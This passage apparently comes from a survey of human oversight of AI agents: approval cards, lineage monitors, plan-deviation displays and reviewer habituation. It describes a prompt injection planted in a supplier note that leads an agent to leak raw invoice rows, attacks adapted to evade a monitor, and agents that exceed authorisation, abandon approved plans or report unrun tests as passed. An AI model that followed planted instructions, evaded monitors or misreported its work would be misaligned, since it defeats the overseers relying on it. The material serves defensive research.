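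PAYMENTS    38 people, 705.00 EUR in total
              37 refunds of 15.00 EUR
               1 refund of 150.00 EUR: L. Moreau
            You can't recall these. You would have
            to ask each person to pay you back.

EMAILS      38, one to each person above
              "Your gala entry fee"     [Read all]
              No attachments
            You can't recall these.

FILES       1 changed: entries.csv  [Show changes]
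            You can restore it until someone else
            edits it.

NOT KNOWN   Whether the bank charges for refunds
            Whether the payment service sends
            messages of its own

[Run]   [Refuse]
```

The refund of 150 euros is probably a typing error in the club's list. The command would look the same without it, and a treasurer who saw only the total of 705 euros might not notice that it should be 570. Grouping equal amounts makes the odd one stand out.

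The card shows whether each effect can be undone, because a single label for the whole command would be wrong for part of it. "Reversible" would be true only of the file, and "Irreversible" would hide that the file is easy to restore. The card also explains what recovering the money would involve, which matters more to the treasurer than the label.

It is safer for the card to also list messages that a service sends automatically. Moving a meeting and then moving it back restores the calendar, but everyone invited may have received two emails. Waghmare and Sufi rate a change with incidental notifications by whether the change itself is recoverable, but they acknowledge that reviewers who count the notifications will rate it higher.

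If the treasurer approves, the host program first has to restore the files to their state before the rehearsal. Otherwise `entries.csv` might already mark everyone as refunded, and the script would do nothing. The host program then runs the script with real connections, but compares each payment and email with the approved list and stops at the first difference. Some refunds may have gone out by then, so the new request should begin with the number already sent.

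This comparison can't always be exact. A message may include the time or a random reference number that changes with each run, and the host program has to ignore such fields or it will never find a match. It should ignore as few as possible, because an unapproved change in an ignored field would go unnoticed. The stand-in services also send invented replies, so if the real payment service declines a refund, the script may do something it didn't do in the rehearsal.

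The host program should state specifically what it could not determine. After a rehearsal, it can give a reason such as "The script stopped after 60 seconds, so later effects are unknown" or "This file is too large to compare", which is more useful than Weng's general label "uninspectable". Caper's instructions tell its model not to treat a lack of observed connections as proof of safety. A card shown to people can make the same point if it uses the wording "No connections in one test run" instead of "Does not use the network".

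## Showing how a chain of actions adds up

An effects report describes one command, so even a complete report can omit the reason to refuse. In Hossain and colleagues' example, an agent is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. A rehearsal of its last step would list one email to the auditor with one attachment, `report.csv`, but would not show that the file contains raw invoice rows.

### Why no single request reveals the problem

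The user has asked the agent to reconcile supplier invoices, so the agent reads them. It also reads a note from a supplier, in which someone has planted instructions for the agent. The agent follows those instructions and copies the raw rows into `report.csv`. Then it asks to send that file to the auditor.

Reading the invoices is part of the job. Copying rows into another file on the user's own computer discloses nothing, and the user wants the auditor to receive a file. The last step, sending the file, breaks the restriction only because of the earlier copying.

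Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. In a local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, the tool call contains the evidence, and highlighting the recipient would help a reviewer catch it. But in the invoice case the recipient is correct, so highlighting it would probably reassure people.

A request that showed the whole attachment could prevent this leak, because a reviewer who opened `report.csv` would see the rows. That doesn't help when the request has no attachment. Suppose an agent moves a salary list into a folder called "Summer party" and an hour later asks to share the folder with all staff. The reviewer would see only the folder's name and the group receiving access. Spending limits have the same weakness, since four orders of 60 euros are each within a 200-euro limit but total 240 euros.

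### Tracing where a file came from

To connect these steps, the host program needs lineage, a record of which earlier data a file or message came from. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks lineage by logging the agent's tool calls, with their arguments and observed effects. It ignores the agent's own account of its work. From the log, it builds a network of links showing where each file's data came from and who has gained access to it.

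When the agent writes a new file, the monitor applies one rule:

```
L(new file)  ⊇  L(input 1) ∪ L(input 2) ∪ … ∪ L(input k)
```

L is the lineage of a file, ∪ combines sets, and ⊇ means "contains at least". The new file's lineage includes the lineage of everything that went into it, so `report.csv` has the raw invoice rows in its lineage, and so does any copy of it. The agent can rename the file, split it or merge it with another without losing that lineage.

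The rule is deliberately cautious and counts an input even if none of its text ends up in the new file. In the invoice example, the permitted totals also come from the raw rows, so a monitor that blocked every file derived from those rows would block the job the user asked for. The monitor also has to consider how the agent made the file, which is why Hossain and colleagues' monitor checks the limit "summary totals only" against the recorded steps. This should work well if the agent used a tool that adds up a column, but it is harder if the agent wrote its own script, because the output could contain anything.

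Before an action with outside consequences, the monitor uses the lineage to work out the action's effect and compares that effect with the user's restriction. It then returns one of three verdicts: allowed, violation or unknown. "Unknown" means that the lineage is incomplete, perhaps because a tool left no record of the files it read. Hossain and colleagues make this a separate verdict so that the monitor doesn't treat missing evidence as a sign of safety or as proof of a violation.

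Their definition lists the unknown case first. Under a strict reading, a file with raw rows and one untraceable input would count as unknown, even though the raw rows alone break the restriction. An approval request should show both the raw rows and the untraceable input.

Lineage is less reliable when information passes through the language model. If the model reads the invoice rows and later types a figure into an email, no file connects the two. The host program could count everything the model has read as an input, but then almost every later message would have the raw rows in its lineage. Lineage also can't trace a hidden influence on a choice. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that may share when its user is free but not why the user is busy. If a confidential interview affects which free times the agent offers, no private text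 leaves the calendar, and someone can detect the leak only by comparing two runs.

### Stating the combined effect

Hossain and colleagues' approval request, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, follows four principles:

1. Quote the user's restriction word for word, so that the reviewer doesn't have to remember it.
2. Show the exact tool, file and recipient from the monitor's record, and check again if any of them change after the review.
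3. State the combined effect of the action and the relevant earlier steps.
4. Link every claim to the events that support it, and show where evidence is missing.

In the invoice example, the user's restriction appears at the top of the screen. The file's history and the pending email are side by side below it. The statement "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" appears just above the buttons, followed by a note that the email would send the file to the auditor. The ledger highlights the two events behind the statement, selecting the rows and writing the file, and the reviewer can open both.

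The statement doesn't call the email a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with the restriction. This made the experiment fairer, because a verdict would have given the ledger group a fact that the other groups lacked. It's less clear whether a product should leave the verdict out. A line such as "This appears to break your instruction" would probably stop more people who are in a hurry. But people used to that warning may assume that an action without it is allowed, and the monitor misses some violations. Hossain and colleagues did not test a version with a verdict.

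### What the volunteers approved

The ledger was the fourth design in Hossain and colleagues' experiment with 80 volunteers recruited through social media. The four groups made 960 decisions in total. The scenarios covered email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, in workflows of up to 12 steps.

| What the request showed | Bad requests approved | Acceptable requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time per decision | Workload score |
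|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Arguments, restriction and chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

The ledger made volunteers more suspicious mainly of the bad requests. The group that saw it approved 37 fewer of its 120 bad requests than the group that saw the short description, but only 7 fewer of its 120 acceptable ones.

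Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. However, the two simplest designs did not show the user's restriction, and it was added at the same time as the chronological log, so we can't tell from the study how much each one helped. Someone who has just read "summary totals only" knows what to look for, so quoting the restriction may account for much of the gain, and it is far easier to add than lineage tracking.

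The log and the ledger contained the same facts, so comparing them tests whether organising the facts helps. People approved 39 bad requests with the log and 29 with the ledger. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task and the length of the workflow, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced bad approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The ledger probably helps, but the data are consistent with no effect, and 20 people per design are too few to be sure.

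The other comparisons between the two are also uncertain. People approved two fewer acceptable requests with the ledger, but the interval includes a loss of up to 10.9 points. The gain in comprehension could be zero. The ledger's clearest advantage is speed. People decided about five seconds faster with it, though the interval for that saving starts at 0.1 seconds. Both designs took about twice as long as the short description and were much more demanding than it was.

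Refusals of acceptable requests matter more outside the experiment, where bad requests are rare. Suppose 10 requests in 1,000 are bad and people behave as they did in the study. Switching from the log to the ledger would prevent about one bad approval and lead people to refuse about 16 more acceptable requests. The switch is worthwhile if the bad request would leak a client's records and a refusal takes only a minute to deal with, but not if the worst outcome is an untidy folder.

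The ledger was supposed to help most with cumulative violations. People approved 29 of 80 of these with the log and 22 of 80 with the ledger. But approvals of local violations, which don't depend on earlier steps, fell by a similar share of requests, from 10 of 40 to 7 of 40. Part of the benefit may therefore come from putting a plain sentence above the buttons, not from connecting the steps.

Where the violation depended on a link across several steps, there was no improvement at all. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either design. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one statement compresses too much, and they suggest showing the derivation step by step. For a longer version of the invoice example, that could look like this:

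```
Send this email?

  To            Hale Audit
  Attachment    report.csv

YOU WROTE       "Summary totals only"

HOW THE AGENT MADE report.csv
  Step 3   Copied 214 invoice rows from
           invoices.xlsx to march.csv          [Open]
  Step 6   Added supplier names and saved
           the result as merged.csv            [Open]
  Step 9   Renamed merged.csv to report.csv    [Open]

IF YOU SEND IT
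  Hale Audit receives 214 invoice rows with
  supplier names.

[Send]   [Refuse]
```

The card leaves out steps that did not affect the file, such as reading the calendar. It includes the number of rows at the start and the end, so the reviewer can see that no change dropped any rows. Nobody has tested this layout, and a file made from forty earlier ones would need a shorter layout.

### When the statement is missing or wrong

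Everyone in the ledger group saw a correct statement, but in a product the monitor has to find the violation first. Hossain and colleagues tested this separately. Their monitor detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2%), labeled seven as allowed and marked six as unknown. On 120 harmless actions, it raised five false alarms and marked two as unknown.

Hossain and colleagues count the unknowns as misses, which is strict, because a card that shows a gap does not mislead anyone. The seven violations that passed as allowed are more worrying, since the reviewer would see an incomplete or reassuring statement. All seven could occur in real use as they did in the tests, but the 120 violations were scripted variants of only 24 scenarios, so the detection rate for unfamiliar cases could be quite different.

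The full monitor caught 69 of 80 cumulative violations. It caught 48 without the links between files, and only 16 without any record of how earlier steps added up. When Hossain and colleagues removed the comparison with the user's restriction, the monitor caught 30 and raised three times as many false alarms. A general warning about sensitive data is therefore a poor substitute for checking what the user forbade.

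The number the monitor caught fell to 60 of the 80 when the researchers used a fixed set of attacks adapted to evade it, and to 51 when it could see only part of what the tools did.

The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues tested this with two small, openly available models as agents. Blocking reduced the number of runs under attack in which the agents caused forbidden effects from 52 to 6 of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 of 120 for the other. With blocking on, each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs.

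These results come from a different test, so they don't compare directly with the volunteers' decisions. Still, people approved nearly a quarter of the bad requests even when shown a correct statement. If the host program can establish that an action breaks an explicit restriction, it should block the action and explain why. A person's judgement is more useful when the verdict is unknown. With partial records, blocking every unknown action reduced the share of harmless runs that the agent completed to 76.7%.

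### Faster checking and false confidence

A clear display can also make people more confident in a wrong answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found signs of this in two further studies of Magentic-UI, the browser agent whose wordy record of its work had left users unaware of its errors.

In one study, twelve people used three kinds of summary to judge whether an agent had answered questions correctly. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A short text linked its claims to screenshots. A checklist showed whether the answer met each requirement of the task and listed the assumptions the agent had made. People identified 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each summary came with different questions, which may explain some of the difference.

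People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's steps seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". The flowchart encouraged this mistake because it showed a sensible sequence of steps but left out the details that the agent had got wrong. A lineage diagram could mislead people in the same way, so it should include what each step did to the data, as the auditor's card does.

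Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built the checklist into Magentic-UI's record and linked each item to the relevant passage and screenshot. Another twelve people each judged four answers with this new display and four with a version of the original. Half of the answers were wrong.

People judged 37 of 48 answers correctly (77.1%) with the new display and 35 (72.9%) with the original. The reported averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The two extra correct judgements came from people accepting two more right answers with the new display.

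When people did find an error, they took 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the original, but the interval for this difference includes zero. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, compared with 3.6 with the original. The standardised size of that increase was 0.85, which is usually considered large, but its interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88. With only 11 such judgements per display, the increase is a reason for caution, but the estimate of its size is too uncertain to rely on.

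The researchers suspect that the green ticks on the checklist contributed to the false confidence. They wrote the checklist by hand from the agent's own record, so a requirement wrongly recorded as met got a green tick. A ledger built from actual tool calls would avoid errors in the agent's account, but it could mislead people in the same way if the monitor missed a violation.

The statements in Hossain and colleagues' study were correct, and people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log. An easy-to-read statement may therefore help people judge how sure to be when it is right, but mislead them when it is wrong. Hossain and colleagues call for a study with deliberately wrong statements, which would test this directly.

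People's confidence is a poor guide to whether a design works. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a study in which 36 people oversaw agents. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, while their success at finding defects varied considerably. Many ran tests and inspected the output but never looked at the one thing that would have exposed the fault.

### What approving a plan reveals

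If the agent proposes a plan, a reviewer can also look at the chain before it begins. The plan puts steps next to each other that would otherwise appear in separate requests. "Move the salary list to the party folder" followed by "Share the party folder with all staff" is much easier to question than either step alone. Refusing at this point causes little disruption, because the agent hasn't done anything yet.

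A plan would not have helped in the invoice example. The agent would have proposed to calculate the totals, save them in `report.csv` and send the file to the auditor, which is what the user wanted. The agent read the planted note only after it started work, and its request to send `report.csv` would still have matched the plan.

Plans also leave out most of what an agent does. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 recorded sessions of developers working with coding agents. A typical plan had six steps, while a typical session had 59 actions. Unlike Terraform's saved plan, an agent's plan only describes what the agent intends to do, and nothing stops the agent from doing something else unless the host program checks.

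Some evidence suggests that plans prevent problems. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 48 people four ways to supervise an agent on live websites. Agents took problematic actions less often under the strategies that used plans, but plans did not help people as much with stopping such actions once they became visible. Approving a plan may therefore reduce the number of bad requests without making people better at refusing the ones that remain.

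Showing people a plan may also lead them to trust an agent more than they should. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) had people edit an agent's plan and then follow the steps as the agent carried them out. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite it as evidence that involving people in planning does not lead them to trust the agent appropriately. That agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so it may have made different kinds of errors. With any agent, though, checking the plan would do little to catch mistakes made while carrying it out.

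Users seem to complain more about agents departing from a plan than about the plan itself. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) categorizes failures that users reported when they delegated tasks to agents. In 763 cases (11.5%), the agent departed from the expected course, such as a plan the user had agreed to. Users reported unexpected or needlessly complicated plans in 117 cases (1.8%), perhaps partly because they can correct a bad plan before it does damage.

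### Showing departures from a plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could compare plans with actions in 2,646 of the sessions. On average, the agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps. This figure is rough because a model extracted the steps from the agents' messages, and in a hand-checked sample, about a fifth of the extracted steps were not in the messages. The comparison also used only six broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so an agent that planned to edit one file but edited another counted as following its plan.

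The score for how far each session strayed from its plan was based on the longest sequence of planned steps that appeared in the record in the right order, allowing for other actions in between. Suppose the plan is to read a file, edit it, run the tests and upload it. If the agent reads, edits and uploads the file but skips the tests, three of the four steps match, and the score is 1 − 3/4, or 0.25. The average score was 0.357.

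When an agent strayed from its plan, the developer was no more or less likely to change its code later. Many departures are harmless, such as skipping the creation of a folder that already exists. If the host program requested approval for each one, most of the interruptions would be unnecessary. It should request approval again when a departure changes something the user relied on, such as who receives a file, how much the agent spends or whether it makes a backup first. It can list the other departures without stopping.

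The agent's final report is a poor place to look for departures from its plan. The reports in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions referred to only 9.4% of the actions taken. When an agent followed its plan, the report tended to match what it had done, but the further it strayed, the more the report resembled the original plan. A user who compared the report with the plan would therefore be reassured when the agent had done something else. The host program has to use the tool calls to detect departures.

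The system also has to bring departures from the plan to the user's attention. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 17 developers, who rarely watched their agents work, so a live list of steps would have been little use to them. The next approval request is a better place to show a departure, because the user has to look at it anyway.

*PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that operates desktop programs and websites. When the agent or the user proposes a change to the plan, the system shows the current and proposed plans side by side, with a short summary of the differences. A status bar shows whether the plan is a draft, a proposal or locked, and a timeline keeps the earlier versions. The side-by-side view meets a request from several participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, who wanted to see more clearly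 what had changed since the previous plan.

In PLOVER, a new plan can change only the steps the agent hasn't carried out yet. This matters for approval because an agent that could rewrite finished steps could make the plan match whatever it had done.

Venkatesan and colleagues tested the system on 26 tasks that the agent had failed to complete fully on its own. With an average of about two corrections per task from the paper's first author, the agent completed 17 fully and six partially. The results show that the agent's failures were repairable, but because the first author knew the system thoroughly, they don't show whether an ordinary user would notice those failures.

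Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend showing both planned steps that have no matching action and actions that have no matching step. Suppose a parents' association asks an agent to move its mailing list to a new newsletter service, and the secretary approves a plan of four steps. Later the agent asks to import the list:

```
Import 640 addresses into the new service?

DIFFERENT FROM THE PLAN YOU APPROVED AT 9:40

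  Not done      Step 2: Remove people who have
                unsubscribed
                640 addresses exported,
                640 ready to import       [Show both]

  Not planned   Created a public link to
                members.csv at 9:52       [Remove link]

AS PLANNED
  Step 1        Exported the member list
  Step 3        Import the list  (this request)
  Step 4        Send you a test email  (not yet)

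[Import]   [Refuse]   [Show all 31 actions]
```

The import is in the plan, so a host program that only checked whether each action had a matching step would let it through. But the agent skipped the step before it, so people who had unsubscribed would start receiving the newsletter again. The public link is a separate problem that the secretary might never have discovered from the import request alone.

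Matching actions to steps is the difficult part. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judge whether the record of a session supported claims in the agent's final report. The model accepted 37 of 63 claims that a person found unsupported. In one example from the sample, an agent reported that all tests had passed, but it had searched the test files without running them. A newer model should do better, but a lenient one would mark step 2 as done because the agent had opened the mailing list. Comparing the number of addresses before and after doesn't depend on a model's judgement, and here it shows that the agent removed nobody.

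## Fitting the request to the reviewer's attention

A card that shows an action's effects, its history and its departures from a plan takes time to read. Reading one once or twice an hour is reasonable, but developers who use Claude Code face dozens or hundreds of approval decisions a day, often in the middle of other work, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic tested how well people handle this many decisions and used the result to justify taking most of the decisions away from them.

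### A dangerous command among routine ones

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers used Claude Code in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the request's text had changed. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour the study measured.

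Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused the command. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second language model (the classifier) allows or blocks actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused six that it allowed. Both therefore stopped 137 commands, and neither stopped 110. Adding a human check to the classifier would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

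The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests.

Figures from ordinary use are consistent with this. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* earlier reported a 93% approval rate for permission requests.

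Many users avoid the requests. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of damage and security flaws, and automatic approval was part of the cause in 80 of them. They explain that people accept this risk to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. A more demanding request may therefore protect the people who read it but lead others to turn off the checks.

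### How far the result reaches

Anthropic studied its own product and published the result to explain a change it was making to it. The article doesn't list the dangerous commands or describe the testers' experience, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was to the people who missed it.

Having nothing of their own to lose probably made testers less careful. Someone who would never delete their own files may not care about a folder in a test environment. But people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual, and the published figures don't show which effect was larger.

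The fall from 17% to 5% looks like habituation, the tendency to respond less to something the more often it appears. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who had already answered 50 requests may have clicked quickly from the start. Choosing the position of the dangerous command at random would help to separate the two explanations, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it did so.

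The experiment also didn't measure how often testers refused harmless requests, so a tester who refused every request would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier article gives some idea of this for the classifier, an earlier version of which wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. That version also let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

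The experiment is good evidence that people miss a dangerous command in Claude Code's usual request after many routine ones. Most importantly for design, though, Anthropic doesn't report trying a second display, so the experiment can't show whether people would also miss the command on a card that began "Deletes 4,200 files outside your project".

Published critics who discuss the experiment mostly accept it. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He wants independent confirmation of another claim in the same article, that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in what the agent reads. His example is a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch files with a helper program, which then steals the user's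 data. A reviewer would have just as much trouble with that command, because it looks like ordinary setup.

People did much better in another experiment, although the two experiments differ in so many ways that the display may not be the reason. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. Each request described the action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved. The technical name of the tool appeared only if the person opened a "more-info" icon.

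The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked the seven unrequested actions 59.6% of the time and allowed the requested ones 94.1% of the time. They spent 142 seconds on average, or about eight seconds per request. The 59.6% figure slightly understates their judgement, because one of the unrequested actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 approved and many users would welcome. Excluding that call, they blocked unrequested actions about 68% of the time.

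Yan's participants answered 18 requests rather than dozens, and had no other work to do. Seven of the requests were bad, which gave participants good reason to stay alert, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among routine ones. The stakes were imaginary in both studies. Yan's result shows that people without technical training can reject most bad requests under favourable conditions. A direct test of the display would have to show Yan's descriptions to Anthropic's testers.

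### Care with code, less care with actions

People who are careful about an agent's work can still be careless about its approval requests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one that built Caper, reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. The researchers recruited 124 through social media and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and 79 through Prolific, a service that finds paid participants for studies. The developers answered in August and September 2026, and nearly two-thirds of them lived in the United States.

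Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the others, 65 of 97 (67%) did so. This difference is small enough to be due to chance.

The 61% includes every developer who often approved at least one of the survey's seven types of action without close review. The figures for single types are lower. Across the whole sample, 21% did this for requests to read passwords and other sensitive files, and 36% for requests to use the internet or connected tools. Some of this is sensible, as when the agent looks up the same documentation for the tenth time.

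Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Of these developers, 70% often did so for at least one type of action, compared with 43% of those who reported no such problem. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected diffs, by contrast, were less likely to skip close review for four types of action, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, but some developers may simply like to look at details.

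These findings rely on developers' own reports, and the researchers didn't ask which actions developers had already allowed in their settings. The researchers also discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished suspiciously fast, and this filtering may have removed some honest answers and kept some false ones. They don't claim that the sample represents developers in general.

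The survey may partly explain why Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. Developers most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), while 34% did so because it was about to run a risky command. Reviewing a plan gives developers their best chance to correct the agent's direction, so they may reject one because they want the task done differently, rather than because they think the plan is dangerous. The high rejection rate shows that people engage with plans, but not that they would notice a dangerous step in one.

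Attention may also decline over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests over seven months. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Between people's earliest and latest reviews, comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%, and the reviewers whose approval rates rose most were the ones who commented less.

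The agents may have written better code by the end, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, so they can't rule this out. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers were not just becoming more lenient in general, but this is also consistent with only the agents having improved. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they clicked through familiar permission prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were short of time.

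### What older warnings taught

Permission requests on phones and in browsers had the same problem long before agents. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) studied the list of permissions that Android then showed users before they installed an app. They surveyed 308 users online and observed 25 others in a laboratory. In each group, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Only 3% of the online group correctly answered all three questions about what specific permissions allowed. The list was accurate, but it used technical categories and appeared after people had decided they wanted the app. An agent's request similarly arrives when the user wants the task to continue.

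People can approve a request out of habit when it looks familiar. In *Trained to Accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) tested twelve versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more a dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. Polite wording and buttons that stressed a free choice made people less likely to consent. The researchers concluded that years of licence agreements had trained people to click "accept" on similar dialogs. If an agent's approval requests all look the same, users will probably come to recognise the format and stop reading the contents.

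*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded more than 25 million browser warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious and deceptive sites and about a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past a third of Firefox's warnings about security certificates, but 70.2% of Chrome's. The two browsers' certificate warnings differed in several ways at once, so we can't tell from this gap which feature works best. Continuing was also sometimes right, since a harmless site can have a faulty certificate. Still, the results are enough to reject the idea that people click through every warning whatever it looks like.

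*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) tested whether changing a warning's appearance reduces habituation. Brain scans showed that activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw the same security warning, but much less when the warning looked different each time. However, the scans measured attention, and a person can pay attention to a warning and still make the wrong decision.

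*Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) examines something closer to the problem with approvals. Participants repeatedly saw the same dialog, in which one field held nothing useful until critical information appeared there. Some versions briefly stopped people from continuing until they had attended to the field. People who saw those versions were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as people who saw the plain dialog. This supports forcing a pause at the important detail, if the software can identify it.

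### A budget for reading

Suppose an agent makes 60 requests in a day. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision time was 16.3 seconds with a short description and 33.2 seconds with their Cumulative Consent Ledger. At those rates, the 60 requests would take about 16 minutes with the short description and about 33 minutes with the ledger. The real totals would be higher, because the medians don't capture the extra time from a few slow decisions, and because people need time to get back to what they were doing.

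The host program could instead keep the ledger for the riskiest requests. Suppose it picks out six of the 60, and that these six contain 80% of the bad ones. The approval rates from the same study then give a rough comparison:

| Treatment of 60 requests | Reading time | Bad requests that run |
|---|---|---|
| Short description for all | 16 minutes | 55% |
| Ledger for all | 33 minutes | 24% |
| Ledger for six, short description for 54 | 18 minutes | 30% |
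| Ledger for six, no request for 54 | 3 minutes | 39% |

The third row looks like a good compromise, since it gets most of the ledger's benefit and takes about two minutes longer than short descriptions alone. But that benefit depends on how good the sorting is. If the six requests include only half of the bad ones, the share of bad requests that run rises from 30% to 40%.

The table's figures also depend on people reading the sixtieth request as carefully as the first. Anthropic's late-session testers refused only about 5% of dangerous commands. If reviewers did no better with the 54 short descriptions, the third row would rise from 30% to about 38%, almost the same as not asking. The reviewer would then spend nearly 15 minutes a day on requests that stop almost nothing. These numbers come from different studies and can't be used to predict results for a particular product, but they show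 why dropping routine requests can reduce safety only slightly.

Filtering out harmless requests doesn't necessarily make people more careful with the rest. In another of Yan's groups, a model approved eight harmless actions itself and sent people the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. People in this group blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, compared with 59.6% among those who saw all 18 requests. The difference may be due to chance, and Yan didn't design the study to explain it, but the results give no sign that filtering improved people's judgement.

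A third group first set rules for four categories: spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved 66.8% of the actions they hadn't requested, compared with 40.3% among people who saw all 18 requests and 46.1% in the group whose requests a model had filtered. In this third group, only people who had chosen "ask" saw these requests, so the groups aren't strictly comparable. The third group may have approved more because they felt they had already taken a precaution by choosing "ask". Yan recommends that the settings screen show how many requests an "ask" rule is likely to produce, with examples.

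Sorting is now the default in at least one major product. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode in the terminal and in VS Code. In this mode, a classifier returns decisions to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The requests that still reach the user will be rarer than before and much more likely to matter, so they need a better display than the one Anthropic's testers saw.

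### What comes first

Take an amateur theatre group whose secretary, Mina, has an agent preparing the programme for a play. She has approved 41 requests to change files in one folder. Now the agent wants to share the cast list and proposes a command that uploads it to a public website. With the usual layout, this would be the forty-second box with a command in it. It could look like this instead:

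```
Upload a file to a public website?

NEW         First upload in this session.
            Your last 41 approvals were for
            changes in /home/mina/theatre.

File        cast-list.pdf, 2 pages         [Open]
Goes to     files.example.org
Readers     Anyone with the link
Undo        You can delete it, but not copies
            that other people have saved.

[Show full command: 3 lines, 212 characters]

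Who should be able to read this file?
  ( ) Only the cast
  ( ) Anyone with the link

[Continue]   [Refuse]
```

The first line states the effect, because a hurried reader may stop there. Yan's requests did something similar, and *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends, based on its findings from practitioners, showing whether an action is recoverable. Like the rest of the card, this line should come from facts the host program has checked, such as the upload's destination, not from the agent's description.

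Putting one effect first pushes the others down, so if a command uploads a file and also deletes the original, the request should state both in its first line. If the host program can't work out what a command does, the request should begin with "Effects unknown" and the full command.

### What opens on demand

Mina's card shows the command's size but hides the command itself until she clicks a button. That saves her from reading 212 characters that she may not understand. But most people will never click the button, so anything behind it should count as unread.

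The card should therefore fold away only what it already states in another form. Here the card shows the file and the destination, and the folded text adds the exact syntax. If one of the three lines did something the card didn't mention, the host program would have to show that line. The program should never hide a recipient or an amount to make a card look tidier.

Experts may want the command expanded and the explanation collapsed, instead of the other way around. A setting can allow this, but it should apply to the person, not the agent. Otherwise, the agent could change how much its reviewer sees by choosing a different tool.

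### What to mark as unusual

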